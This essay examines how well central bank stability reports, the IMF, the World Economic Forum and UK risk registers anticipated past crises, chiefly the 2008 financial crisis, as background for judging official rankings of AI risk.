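# How well official risk reviews anticipate crises, and what that implies for official AI risk rankings

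## What official risk reviews are and what counts as anticipating a crisis

An official risk review is a regular published assessment of the dangers facing a financial system, a country or the world. Central banks, governments and international bodies write them, and some rank the dangers by likelihood, severity or both. Several now include artificial intelligence among the dangers. How much to trust those AI entries depends partly on how well the same kinds of review anticipated banking crises, pandemics and wars, a record that goes back nearly thirty years.

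Three kinds of review have a long enough record to check: central banks' financial stability reports, the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of global risks, and national governments' risk registers. The International Monetary Fund, which monitors its member countries' economies, also publishes reviews similar to the central banks' reports.

### Who writes the reviews, and for whom

A financial stability report is a central bank's periodic account of weaknesses in the financial system and of the shocks that could expose them. Central banks in the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden began publishing these reports in the second half of the 1990s, after banking crises early in that decade, according to *Communication for financial crisis prevention* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2024), a retrospective by staff of the European Central Bank (ECB). In *Financial Stability Reports*, the economist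 Čihák counted about 80 that were appearing regularly by early 2012. Most central banks publish twice a year, and a few publish once. They write for policymakers, the financial industry and the general public, but most of the 86 people who answered the ECB's 2024 reader survey worked at central banks or in finance.

The Financial Policy Committee, which includes the governor and the head of the financial markets regulator, writes the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) and presents it to Parliament. UK law requires the committee to write a report twice each calendar year. It must also state how far its earlier actions worked. The UK government's *Meeting minutes* (2026) record that the finance minister and the governor discussed the previous December's edition on 26 February.

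The time horizon of these reports is vaguer. The ECB's staff describe a "medium-term perspective" without specifying its length. They have a practical reason to look more than a few months ahead, since some remedies are slow. For instance, regulators can raise or release the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion of capital, but banks get a year's notice before an increase takes effect.

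The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* is "official" only in a loose sense, because the Forum is a private foundation and no government is responsible for the contents. The *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the 21st annual edition, is based on a survey of over 1,300 people from universities, business, governments, international organisations and civil society. They assess risks for the current year and over the next two and ten years.

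A national risk register is a government's published list of emergencies the country might face, placed by likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment, written for people who plan for emergencies, including those in businesses and voluntary groups. The register has never kept to a strict yearly timetable. Three years passed between the 2020 and 2023 editions, and in 2025 the government began updating entries whenever it had better evidence, as *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity planners, explains. These assessments cover short periods. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that officials judged the chance of serious cyberattacks over two years, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), a companion document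 on health threats, looks five years ahead. The UK government covers slower dangers separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which lists 26.

### Vulnerabilities and triggers

A bank may take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money out for thirty years. It may run this way for decades without trouble, but the mismatch is a vulnerability, meaning a lasting weakness that would make a shock worse. If a false rumour of losses then leads customers to rush to withdraw their money, the bank has to sell its loans for whatever it can get. The rumour is the trigger, the event that exposes the vulnerability. A fraud or a jump in interest rates might have had the same effect, and the same rumour would have done no harm to a bank with plenty of cash.

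Central banks concentrate on vulnerabilities rather than triggers. The U.S. Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls triggers "shocks" and treats them as inherently hard to predict, whereas staff can monitor vulnerabilities as they build up or recede. The report tracks four vulnerabilities: asset prices that are high relative to fundamentals, heavy borrowing by households and businesses, heavy borrowing by financial firms, and funding that investors can withdraw quickly. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that novel risks may fall outside this framework.

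This division of labour seems reasonable, but it means we can't judge every review by the same standard. A stability report that identified the right weakness but the wrong trigger has mostly succeeded. Getting the trigger wrong is a much bigger failure for a risk register, which consists largely of triggers such as floods, attacks and outbreaks.

### Rankings, probabilities and scenarios

Reviews make three kinds of claim about a danger, and they are easy to confuse. For a pandemic, "fourth out of 33" is a ranking. It places the pandemic above some dangers and below others, but the order could be the same whether all 33 were remote or all were imminent. "Between 5% and 25% over five years" is a probability. "Half the population falls ill" is a scenario, which describes what the emergency would look like without estimating how likely it is.

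The World Economic Forum ranks risks using a survey. For the two-year and ten-year horizons, respondents score the severity of each of 33 risks from 1 to 7, without estimating its likelihood, and the Forum averages the scores. For the current year, each respondent picks the single risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and the Forum counts the votes. "Geoeconomic confrontation", in which states use trade, sanctions and investment as weapons, came top for 2026 with 18% of the votes, which doesn't mean it had an 18% chance of causing a crisis. If every respondent thought a trade war was the most likely cause, at 30%, and armed conflict the next most likely, at 29%, the trade war would get 100% of the votes.

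For each danger in the UK register, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the emergency. The Cabinet Office, which runs the register, defines likelihood in *Risk assessments* as the percentage chance that this scenario will occur at least once in the assessment period. Officials place the likelihood in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and score the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, on the assumption that up to half the population develops symptoms.

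The 5–25% range in that entry is wide, equivalent to about 1% to nearly 6% a year over five years. It applies only to the severe version, so a milder pandemic could occur without showing the estimate to be right or wrong. UKHSA, the UK's health agency, describes its own scenarios as the worst plausible form of a risk, not a prediction of the most likely outcome.

### Four questions to ask of each warning

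"Did they see it coming?" runs together several things that can come apart. Four narrower questions are easier to answer.

1. Did the reviewers list the danger before it struck, in terms specific enough for a reader to recognise it?
2. Did they get its likelihood right, if they gave one?
3. Did they get its severity right?
4. Did anyone act on the warning?

A government can list a flood as a risk and get its likelihood about right, yet underestimate the damage and build no flood wall. People other than the reviewers are usually responsible for the failure to act, and there is little evidence on how reviews affect action. In the ECB's survey of its review's readers, over 85% of respondents reported that the review influences their policy advice, but the 86 respondents were volunteers, and advice does not always change decisions.

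Over many years, a review's record includes hits (warned events that happened), misses (unwarned events that happened), and false alarms (warned events that did not happen). Misses and false alarms trade off against each other. A reviewer who warns of everything every year will never miss, but people will eventually stop listening. Fell and colleagues (2024) described the same problem for central banks, which lose credibility if they warn too early or too late. Any count therefore needs a deadline for warned events to happen, because otherwise each false alarm could be treated as a hit that has not happened yet.

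Probabilities need a different check, because a single event rarely proves one wrong. If officials give a disaster a 10% chance and it happens, they may have been wrong or the country may have been unlucky. The first comparison is with the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in the past. If serious floods have come in one year out of five, a reviewer who says 20% every year has added nothing to the historical record.

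Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If officials are well calibrated, between 5% and 25% of the emergencies they put in the 5–25% band should happen within the period. Discrimination is the ability to rate events that happen as more likely than events that do not. The Record reported that officials compiling the UK register rated an accidental technology failure in critical financial infrastructure as more likely (over 25%) than a serious cyberattack (5–25%). One pair is little evidence of discrimination, but over many such pairs the event rated more likely should happen more often. A reviewer who gives floods a 20% chance every year may have excellent calibration but has no discrimination, because the estimate is the same in years with floods as in years without them.

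### The objection that reviews are not forecasts

Many of the people who write official risk reviews would reject judging them by whether they anticipate crises. In *From dictionaries to AI*, an ECB study that also measures the tone of two decades of the bank's reviews, Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026) argue that financial stability communication is not economic forecasting and should not be judged as if it were. They say a sound review may look wrong afterwards because the shock never came, the weakness unwound more gently than expected, or somebody took preventive action.

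A warning that helps prevent a crisis can look like a false alarm. Suppose a central bank warns that banks hold too little capital, regulators make them raise more, and the extra capital keeps any bank from failing in the next recession. Counting every warning that wasn't followed by a crisis as a mistake would penalize reviewers whose warnings worked along with those whose warnings were wrong.

The objection that a warning may prompt action that prevents the crisis is a serious one for apparent false alarms. It is a much weaker defence of misses, because prevention cannot explain why a crisis that did happen was absent from the list. Severity estimates can also still be checked, because they describe how bad a crisis would be if it happened, and anyone can compare that description with the damage afterwards. The objection barely applies to many entries in a risk register, such as drought,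 because a warning can reduce the harm from a drought but cannot prevent it.

A warning can prevent the crisis it predicted, and so look like a false alarm, only if somebody acts on it. Official action usually leaves a record, such as new rules or capital requirements. Where there is no such record, reviewers can't excuse an apparent false alarm by saying that their warning prevented the crisis. Čihák and three co-authors compared 132 countries over 2000–09 and found no significant difference in financial stability between those that published a stability report and those that did not. If published warnings often prevented crises, there should be some difference. The comparison is imperfect because some countries, such as Norway and Sweden, started their reports in response to a crisis. Countries with clearer and more consistent reports did have more stable financial systems, but this may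 only mean that well-run countries also write good reports.

Official risk reviews also contain reassurances. The Federal Reserve defines a stable system as one that can keep financing households and businesses even when shocks hit it, and in May 2026 it called the US banking system "sound and resilient". Together, these amount to a prediction that the banks will cope when a shock comes. That prediction doesn't depend on which shock comes or when, so the difficulty of forecasting triggers wouldn't excuse its failure.

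The Bank of England's judgements in July 2026 are a small example that is still unfolding. Based on past stress tests, which simulate a crisis on banks' balance sheets, it judged that UK banks could absorb a severe energy price shock and keep lending. It also judged that a memorandum between the United States and Iran had reduced the near-term risks from that year's conflict in the Middle East. By 26 November, energy prices had risen again and the conflict was still disrupting supply, but the Bank reported that the banks had been resilient. Its judgement about the banks has therefore held so far, although the test has been moderate and the evidence is the Bank's own assessment. The easing of risk it saw after the memorandum lasted less than five months, though it had hedged that judgement heavily.

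### Hindsight and long lists

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that people could have foreseen it. Risk reviews encourage this bias because after any disaster somebody can search the old editions and find a line that fits.

The more risks a review lists, the more likely it is to include a crisis that later happens. The 2025 edition of the UK register had 89 entries. If each had only a 5% chance of happening in a given period, four or five would happen on average, and the reviewers could claim to have anticipated each one. Broad labels also make such claims easier. The World Economic Forum's 33 risks include "Economic downturn", "Inflation" and "Extreme weather events", and it is hard to imagine two years in which none of these affected a large part of the world. A crisis's presence on a list is therefore weak evidence that reviewers anticipated it. The evidence is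 stronger if they ranked it above risks that did not happen, or moved it up before the event.

Whether a review anticipated a crisis can depend heavily on how broad a warning counts. For the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026), the New York Fed asked 20 market contacts in March and April which shocks, "if realized", would do the most harm over the next 12 to 18 months, and 70% named an oil shock. By then the conflict in the Middle East had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and oil was trading around $100 a barrel, compared with an average of about $68 over the previous decade. In the autumn 2025 survey, a few months before the conflict, no one named an oil shock, but 48% named "geopolitical risks".

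The autumn survey anticipated the event under the wide label, "geopolitical risks", but missed it completely under the narrow one, an oil shock. The narrow reading seems fairer, since "geopolitical risks" would have covered almost any war, blockade or coup, and a trader or regulator who heeded the warning would not have known to prepare for expensive oil. The contacts were asked about harm, not likelihood, so some may have thought an oil shock quite possible but bearable. Whoever judges the survey has to decide how wide the label is before looking at what happened.

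## Four central banks' stability reports before the 2008 financial crisis

In its April 2007 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England said that the UK financial system "remains highly resilient". Five months later, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders, to withdraw their savings. But the report also described fairly accurately how a crisis might unfold, so whether the Bank anticipated the crisis depends on which parts of the report one judges it by. Much the same is true of the reports that the Swedish, Dutch and Spanish central banks were publishing at the time.

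### The Bank of England's report of April 2007

Bank staff wrote the report under a board of senior officials that included the governor, Mervyn King. The Bank had few tools besides publishing its concerns, because the Financial Services Authority supervised individual banks at the time. The staff called the system resilient but warned that years of stable growth had encouraged financial firms to take more risk for less reward, which left the system more exposed to an abrupt change in conditions.

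They grouped the dangers into six vulnerabilities, carried over from the July 2006 report, and judged how much each had changed in the nine months since. "Probability" meant the chance that something would trigger the vulnerability in the next three years, and "impact" meant the expected damage to the UK financial system if it did.

| Vulnerability | What worried the Bank | Change since July 2006 |
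|---|---|---|
| Low risk premia | Investors accepted very little extra return for holding risky assets, so prices could drop if they grew nervous | Probability up slightly, impact up |
| Corporate debt | Companies were borrowing heavily, often to pay for takeovers | Impact up slightly |
| Large complex financial institutions | Distress at one of 16 giant banks and securities firms could spread | Impact up slightly |
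| Market infrastructure | Everyone relied on a few payment and settlement systems | Impact up slightly |
| Global imbalances | Foreign savings financed a huge US deficit, and the flow could reverse | Probability down slightly |
| UK household debt | Households owed over 150% of their yearly income | Probability up slightly |

The table gave changes and no levels. The staff admitted that the level of a threat is much harder to judge than its direction.

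They did single out one chain of events as increasingly likely. Investors would suddenly demand more compensation for risk, and the prices of risky assets would drop. Credit would become more expensive for companies, and more of them would default. Investors who had bought with borrowed money would have to sell, buyers would disappear, and prices would fall further. Banks that made loans in order to resell them might lose that business. This is close to what happened from the summer of 2007, except that they emphasized corporate loans rather than mortgages.

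By the end of 2006, over 13% of US sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records, were already in arrears. Bank of England staff explained how this happened well in a two-page box. Lenders competed for business by offering low introductory rates and asking for less paperwork. They sold the loans to large banks, which bundled them into bonds and sold those to investors, so the original lender had little reason to check whether the borrower could pay. If a borrower defaulted within months, the large bank could return the loan to the lender. Having to take loans back bankrupted some lenders, which caused losses for the banks that had lent them money.

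But the box was about whether the same thing could happen in other markets, such as corporate lending and commercial property. The staff judged sub-prime too small to threaten the system on its own. They may have been right about the size of the market, but nobody could tell which banks held the bad mortgage bonds or what the bonds were worth, so banks became reluctant to lend to one another for more than short periods.

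The weakness that brought down Northern Rock is also in the report, though not as one of the six. By the end of 2006 UK banks had lent their customers about £530 billion more than customers had deposited with them, a gap equal to 23% of customer lending. They borrowed the difference from other banks and investors, who withdraw their money faster than household savers do. The staff pointed this out but softened the warning by noting that banks had covered much of the gap by selling bonds backed by their own mortgages, and that the borrowing behind the remaining £210 billion or so had, in aggregate, more than three months to run. They also said banks could have problems if they became unable to sell such bonds. In the summer of 2007 the market seized up, and Northern Rock had to ask the Bank for emergency funds.

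In April 2007 the Bank of England counted ten "major UK banks" and called them highly resilient as a group. Within eighteen months, four of the ten had failed or needed rescue. *Financial Stability Reports: How Useful During a Financial Crisis?* (Wilkinson, Spong and Christensson, 2010) lists the rescues. The government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008. In September Lloyds TSB bought the failing HBOS, the country's largest mortgage lender, and the government took over part of Bradford & Bingley. In October the government took a majority stake in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). The Bank had also called a group of large international institutions highly resilient. One of them, Lehman Brothers, went bankrupt in September 2008.

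The evidence behind "highly resilient" was weaker than it looked. The staff cited banks' high profits, their capital ratios, and the low price of insurance against a bank defaulting. But the first vulnerability they listed was that investors were charging too little for risk. If so, the low price of that insurance was another symptom of the problem and hardly evidence that the banks were safe. The profits were also suspect, because the staff themselves doubted whether income from making loans and selling them on would last.

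### How the Bank estimated severity

Three of the Bank's staff published the method behind its severity estimates in the same month, in *A new approach to assessing risks to financial stability* (Haldane, Hall and Pezzini, 2007). They started with an unlikely but plausible shock, traced how it would pass through households, companies and markets, and added up what the major UK banks would lose over three years. They expressed the loss as a share of the banks' core capital (Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits), which absorbs losses while a bank stays open. They ran a moderate and a severe scenario for each vulnerability and sorted the scenarios into three bands by their likelihood over three years: more than 1 in 10, between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, and less than 1 in 30.

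The severe household-debt scenario roughly repeats the British recession of the early 1990s. Output falls by 1.4%, unemployment reaches 10%, house prices drop by 23% and interest rates peak at 11%. Equations fitted to past data are used to estimate arrears from these figures, and losses from arrears. For example, a £100,000 house bought with a £95,000 loan would be worth £77,000 after the price fall. The method deducts 20% of that for the cost of repossession and lost interest, so if the borrowers default, the bank recovers £61,600 and loses about 35% of the loan. If they had borrowed £60,000, the bank would have lost nothing.

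The staff estimated that extra bad debts across all UK household lending would be only £10 billion. The banks would lose more, £13 billion, in interest income, and another £2 billion from higher borrowing costs. The total of £25 billion was 16% of core capital, within a range of £17 billion to £33 billion. The staff judged the chance of something at least this bad to be between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30.

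The estimates for all six severe scenarios, made for the July 2006 report, were as follows.

| Vulnerability | Severe scenario | Loss, £ billion (range) | Share of core capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global imbalances | The dollar falls 30% and US growth stalls | 34 (24–52) | 22% |
| Large complex financial institutions | Defaults among the giants that UK banks had lent to | 33 (18–43) | 21% |
| Corporate debt | A recession at home and abroad, with commercial property down by a third | 32 (21–45) | 21% |
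| UK household debt | A recession in the UK alone | 25 (17–33) | 16% |
| Low risk premia | The extra yield on risky company bonds rises by about 4.5 percentage points | 14 (5–21) | 9% |
| Market infrastructure | The SWIFT payment-messaging network fails for two weeks | 4.7 (1.4–24) | 3% |

These estimates implied that the banks would cope, since they had earned about £40 billion in 2005 and that income would absorb much of the loss before it reduced their capital. When the Bank of England updated the figures in April 2007, it put the losses from most single scenarios at 10–25% of core capital, and those from a global slowdown combined with a market slump at 30–40%. The largest estimate was 30–50%, for a severe flu pandemic.

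Low risk premia, the vulnerability that gave way first, had the second-smallest estimate. Of its £14 billion, only £3.7 billion was for losses on securities that banks held for trading. In its April 2008 *Financial Stability Report* the Bank counted $14 billion of write-downs that the major UK banks had made on mortgage bonds and similar assets in the second half of 2007. That figure left out another $12 billion that RBS had announced provisionally. Together the two sums come to about £13 billion, at roughly two dollars to the pound. So in well under a year, and before the worst months of the crisis, the banks had written off nearly as much on one class of assets as the £14 billion that the Bank's severe case allowed for all losses from low risk premia over three years.

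Part of the shortfall came from the data. The Bank had no figures for individual banks' trading positions, so Haldane and colleagues inferred them from the risk measures that banks published. For the severe case, they assumed that highly rated bonds would lose about 4% of their value, but many highly rated mortgage bonds lost far more. The estimate for the giant institutions had a related flaw, because the staff took the chance of default from the price of default insurance, and such prices existed for only a few years. In March 2006 they implied a chance of about 0.4%. For the severe case, the staff used prices from October 2002, the worst moment in that short record, when the average was 3.5%, and raised the assumed correlation between defaults.

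The biggest omission was the loss of funding. Haldane and colleagues assumed that a troubled bank could always borrow, though at a higher rate. They also assumed that banks would not respond to losses by selling assets or cutting lending, and did not estimate the effects of illiquid markets. They marked the missing effects with arrows on their charts and named the complete withdrawal of funding as a priority for future work. But Northern Rock failed because lenders stopped lending to it, which a method that adds up bad debts could not capture. At the end of 2006, UK banks were writing off mortgages at a rate of just 0.03% a year.

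Adding up losses across ten banks also hides a second problem, which is how the losses are distributed. The banks can bear a loss of £25 billion if each takes its share, but spare capital at one bank does not help another that has run out. The crisis also exposed several vulnerabilities at once. The six severe estimates add up to about 92% of core capital. This overstates the combined risk, since the household and corporate scenarios share a recession and count some of the same lost income. Still, the total is far above the 30–40% that the Bank gave for a combined shock, and the description "highly resilient" depended on that lower figure.

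### The reports of Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain

Wilkinson and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City wanted to know whether a stability report would have helped the United States, which did not publish one at the time. They read the reports that the central banks of the UK, Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain issued between 2006 and 2009. For each country, they compared the risks the staff had named, and how serious the staff thought they were, with what happened.

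The study's design is simple and has obvious weaknesses. The authors chose these four central banks for their long experience writing stability reports, so the sample probably makes such reports in general look better than they are. They used no scoring rule and already knew how the crisis had unfolded. They looked mainly for risks that came true, so it is hard to say how many warnings were false alarms. The study is most useful as a record of what each central bank said and which tests its banks passed.

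Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, gave the most specific warning. In every report from 2006 to 2009, it pointed to the large loans that several Swedish banks had made in the Baltic states, where credit was growing very fast and a slowdown could bring heavy losses. Most of the loans were in euros, so borrowers who earned local currency would owe more if that currency fell. This was far more specific than warnings about "geopolitical risks" or "low risk premia". The Baltic economies then shrank sharply.

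Few people seem to have done much about the Riksbank's warnings. Its governor, Stefan Ingves, complained in November 2009 that those about the Baltics and underpriced risk "were not sufficiently acted upon". He had an interest in saying so, since it put the blame on others. But the Riksbank had also weakened its own case. Its stress test found that the largest Swedish banks could cope with a severe deterioration in Baltic borrowers' creditworthiness, which gave bank directors who believed the test little reason to heed the warning.

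The Riksbank also tested for contagion. Four banks dominated Swedish banking, and each quarter they reported their 15 largest exposures to other firms. The staff assumed that one of the four collapsed and that the others recovered only 25% of what it owed them, then checked how much capital the survivors had left. They judged the danger moderate. They also estimated how far profits would fall if borrowing became more expensive, and found the drop tolerable. As in London, this left out the possibility that banks could not borrow at all. In the autumn of 2008 Swedish banks had trouble getting longer-term funds, and the state began guaranteeing their debts. The big banks did survive, as the tests implied, but nobody can know whether they would have done so without the guarantees.

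Dutch officials saw much the same dangers as the British. In 2006 and 2007 De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, reported that banks were chasing higher returns through complex and opaque securities, and that a sudden loss of appetite for risk could cause serious turbulence. Its March 2007 report included three scenarios: a stagnant economy, an abrupt reversal of global imbalances, and a 30% fall in house prices over three years. The central bank ran them on its own model and had individual banks run tests themselves. Most banks stayed profitable and above the legal minimum of capital, so the central bank concluded that they were adequately protected.

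By the end of 2008 the Dutch government owned almost a third of the country's banking system, after heavy losses and a run at Fortis, the Belgian group that had taken over the Dutch business of the bank ABN AMRO. The Dutch staff had correctly cautioned in the same March 2007 report that panic and herd behaviour are hard to model and that their scenarios might understate the damage, but this did not change their conclusion.

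The Banco de España listed low risk premia, global imbalances and trouble in US and British credit markets. In Spain it worried about rapid lending to the property sector, which banks increasingly funded with money from investors rather than depositors. It ran fewer stress tests. In spring 2007 it modelled a four-quarter recession on the scale of 1993 and found that the share of doubtful loans at the end of 2007 would stay well below the 1993 level, but bad loans usually take longer than that to appear. Later tests, including one with falling house prices, also found that the banks would withstand the turmoil.

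Spanish banks owned few US mortgage bonds, so the first phase of the crisis barely affected them. Then the property market fell, unemployment reached 19.3% by October 2009, and the government had to take over a savings bank, Caja Castilla-La Mancha. The Kansas City study came out in early 2010, too early to judge how the other Spanish banks would fare. They had survived until then, but in 2012 Spain had to borrow from its euro-area partners to rescue much of its savings-bank sector.

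Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that the four central banks had identified the risks well but underestimated how severe they would be. They found little sign that the reports reduced the damage, though they thought the exercise worthwhile and favoured considering one for the United States. They excuse the misjudged severity partly on the grounds that the crisis was unprecedented and that much of it began abroad. The foreign origin is not a very convincing excuse, because all four central banks had named dangers from abroad, and a stress test is meant to estimate what such dangers would do at home.

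### What the Bank of England said once the crisis had begun

The Bank of England published its next report on 25 October 2007, six weeks after the run. In the accompanying press release, *A Repricing of Risk Tests the Resilience of the Financial System* (2007), the deputy governor John Gieve said that a fall in the price of risky debt had been due, but that neither firms nor authorities had anticipated its "speed and ferocity". That describes the error fairly, because the Bank had expected the fall but misjudged how fast and how far it would spread.

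The press release still offered some reassurance, saying that the "strong capital position of UK banks" should help restore confidence and that some markets showed signs of recovery. It also warned that further falls were possible, for example in shares or commercial property.

By the April 2008 report, the adjustment had proved longer and harder than the Bank expected. Bear Stearns, a US securities firm that was not on the Bank's 2007 list of 16 giant institutions, had collapsed in March. But the staff now thought markets had overreacted. They judged that risk premia had gone from unusually low to "temporarily too high", and that confidence would most likely return gradually as investors noticed that some assets were cheap.

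An index of insurance contracts on sub-prime mortgage bonds implied that lenders would eventually lose 38% of the money they lent on mortgages made in the second half of 2006. If lenders recovered half of each bad loan, 76% of borrowers would have to default to cause losses that large. The staff pointed out that both the default rate and the loss on each bad loan would be unprecedented. They inferred that fear and a shortage of buyers had caused a large part of the fall in prices, and that actual losses were unlikely to get that bad unless the economy slowed far more than anyone then expected.

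The argument combines a claim about the final losses on mortgages with a forecast that confidence would recover, but confidence could fail to recover even if the claim was right. A bank that needs cash this week has to sell at this week's price, whatever the mortgages turn out to be worth in ten years. The staff partly recognised this when they wrote that pessimism could become self-fulfilling. Confidence did not return, and within five months Lehman Brothers had failed, credit markets had nearly frozen, and the economy was slowing much more than the staff had assumed.

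To its credit, the Bank did not act as though the trouble was over. It urged banks to raise more capital, and a week before the report went to print it launched a scheme that let them swap unsellable assets for government securities. Its central forecast was wrong, but the precautions it recommended suited what happened.

### Right risks, wrong headline

Good evidence supports the favourable reading of these reports. The Bank of England listed six risks, so a match means more than it would on a list of 89. The changes it published in April 2007 were also in the right direction. The staff raised their ratings of the probability and impact of low risk premia, which set off the crisis. The only risk they marked down was global imbalances, which Wilkinson and colleagues counted as the only one that did not materialise. That count looks generous, because the Bank's example of an infrastructure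 failure was a breakdown of the SWIFT network, and the study's account of the crisis includes nothing similar. Still, the staff had said that they could judge the direction of a risk better than its level, and the record supports that claim.

The most vivid account supporting the favourable case comes from the journalist Conway. *The Moment The Bank of England Predicted The Financial Crisis* describes Conway's visit to the Bank in the summer of 2006, when officials pointed emphatically to a chart of the gap between what banks had lent and what they held in deposits. The gap had grown from zero at the start of 2001 to £500 billion by the end of 2005. According to Conway, no other major policymaking body was drawing attention to this weakness, which froze Northern Rock's funding a year later.

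That recollection has some weight because Conway quotes an article he wrote at the time. But it shows only that officials saw the weakness, which is less than the title claims. Conway also writes that the Bank foresaw a banking collapse and a recession, yet says that its economic forecasts at the time did not predict a recession even if the housing market crashed. Nine months after that briefing, the gap was still not among the six headline vulnerabilities. Conway himself complains that the Bank gave its warning too quietly.

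The critical reading seems stronger for anyone who had to decide whether to prepare for a crisis. "Highly resilient" was a prediction that the banks would cope when a shock came, and it was wrong. The Dutch and Spanish central banks made a similar mistake about their own banks.

A central bank could start a bank run by announcing that the banks are fragile, which may explain some of the headline. But if officials would have written "resilient" whatever they privately thought, readers learned nothing from the word and would have done better to read the chapter on risk transfer.

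The stress tests are harder to excuse, because people in the banks could use them as a reason to do nothing. A list of dangers is only a mild warning when it comes with a calculation that the banks can absorb each one. In April 2007 the Bank of England's three priorities were better stress tests, sturdier payment and settlement systems, and better preparation for managing a crisis. Six months later, with Northern Rock on emergency support, the Bank published its lessons from the turmoil, which again included better stress testing and stronger crisis management.

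## The IMF's warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

The central banks could say in their defense that much of the crisis began abroad, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) could not use that defense, because its job includes warning countries about one another's troubles. It calls this work surveillance. Twice a year its staff publish the *World Economic Outlook*, which mostly covers growth and inflation, and the *Global Financial Stability Report*, which covers banks and markets. They also visit member countries and write a report on each economy for the Executive Board, whose 24 directors represent the members.

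### How the evaluators judged the IMF

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works independently of IMF management, reviewed the IMF's surveillance from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). The evaluators read internal and published documents on 40 economies and interviewed IMF staff, directors, national officials and people at other international bodies. They discarded outlying claims that they could not support with other evidence. Much of the detail is in two background papers with the same main title, Banerji (2010) on the IMF's global reports and Wagner (2010) on its reviews of individual countries.

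The evaluators asked whether IMF staff had identified the vulnerabilities that made the financial system fragile, and what the staff had told member countries about them. They accepted that the IMF had not anticipated the crisis, its timing or its size, but did not judge it on that. This test was fairly lenient, much like the one central banks would choose for themselves, but the evaluators still concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings.

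### Specific worries, cheerful headlines

The staff saw more than this verdict suggests. In their spring 2004 stability report they asked where the credit risk that banks were selling had gone, and whether the buyers could manage it. A year later they called a shortage of liquidity, meaning trouble selling assets quickly for cash, a major "blind spot". Both worries were justified, but the staff expressed them in general terms, did not estimate the size of the problems, and surrounded them with reassurance. In September 2004, for example, they found it "hard to see where" a threat to the whole system could come from in the short term.

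In 2003 the IMF found that about 40% of house price booms ended in busts. In autumn 2004 it estimated that house prices in Australia, Ireland, Spain and the UK were 10–20% higher than economic fundamentals could explain, and US prices about 10% higher. But it looked almost entirely at how a bust would affect spending and construction, and hardly at how it would affect banks. In April 2006 it argued that the effect on the financial sector would probably be limited, because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and lenders had sold much of the risk. Past defaults were a poor guide, because about 40% of the US mortgages made in 2005 were of newer, riskier types.

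The main economic outlook and the public statements based on it were much more optimistic. The April 2004 outlook was "among the rosiest" in a decade. In April 2007 the staff forecast continued strong growth and thought that global risks had declined since September 2006. Many of the national officials the evaluators interviewed had time to read only the executive summaries, so they learned mostly the headlines. Others complained of a "laundry list" of risks with no priorities. Wagner found that the IMF's country reviews rarely gave a risk's probability, relative severity or possible date.

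The IMF did stress one of the Bank of England's six dangers, a disorderly end to global imbalances in which the dollar would plunge and interest rates would jump. When the crisis came, investors instead fled into the dollar, and interest rates fell to new lows. The evaluators thought that IMF staff were right to worry about the imbalances but that they missed how foreign money flowing in was feeding risks inside the financial system.

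The staff's warnings were no blunter in private meetings. At the Board's confidential sessions on the world economy between 2004 and 2008, the staff cited oil prices more often than any other risk and mentioned credit derivatives (contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults) only once.

Many people inside the IMF objected. One director told colleagues in spring 2005 that the staff were describing "the calm before the storm". That August, Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, argued at a Federal Reserve conference that pay incentives and new financial products were encouraging hidden risks, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. He considered this unlikely but very costly if it happened. The IMF posted the speech on its website, but its staff did not take up the argument in their flagship reports.

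In a June 2006 paper, a team of IMF financial experts pointed out that banks in several countries were heavily exposed to US mortgages, and that nobody knew where the risk had ended up. The team judged that US and euro area banks would withstand the shocks it had been asked to examine, but it called its information "crude and partial" and wanted more. According to Banerji, one staff member said the paper "disappeared into hyperspace".

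The IMF's estimates improved once the crisis had begun. In autumn 2007 its staff put losses at $170–200 billion, and in spring 2008 at about $1 trillion, a figure some senior officials in advanced countries called alarmist. Just after Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, IMF experts concluded that Lehman Brothers would suffer most from Bear's troubles, and that under certain conditions the chance of the entire system defaulting was over 20%. Such estimates had been missing for years, but the IMF did not publish this one. In July, two months before Lehman failed, staff told the Board that the risk of a financial "tail event", an unlikely disaster, had eased.

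### The countries left out of the Vulnerability Exercise

After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF created the Vulnerability Exercise to identify the next countries in danger. Starting in 2001, several departments jointly rated emerging economies for weaknesses in their government finances, financial sectors and dealings with the rest of the world. Using data from September 2007, staff gave a medium or high vulnerability rating to every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme. The evaluators counted this as a success, though they did not discuss how many countries with the same ratings avoided a crisis.

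The exercise did not cover advanced economies. Some senior staff and directors had suggested adding them in 2003–04, and the evaluators could not fully establish why this was not done. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments concerned. Another reason was the view that credit booms were rarer and less costly in industrial countries, which staff gave in April 2004 as grounds for limiting a study of such booms to emerging markets. Yet several advanced economies, including Sweden and Japan, had had serious financial crises not long before.

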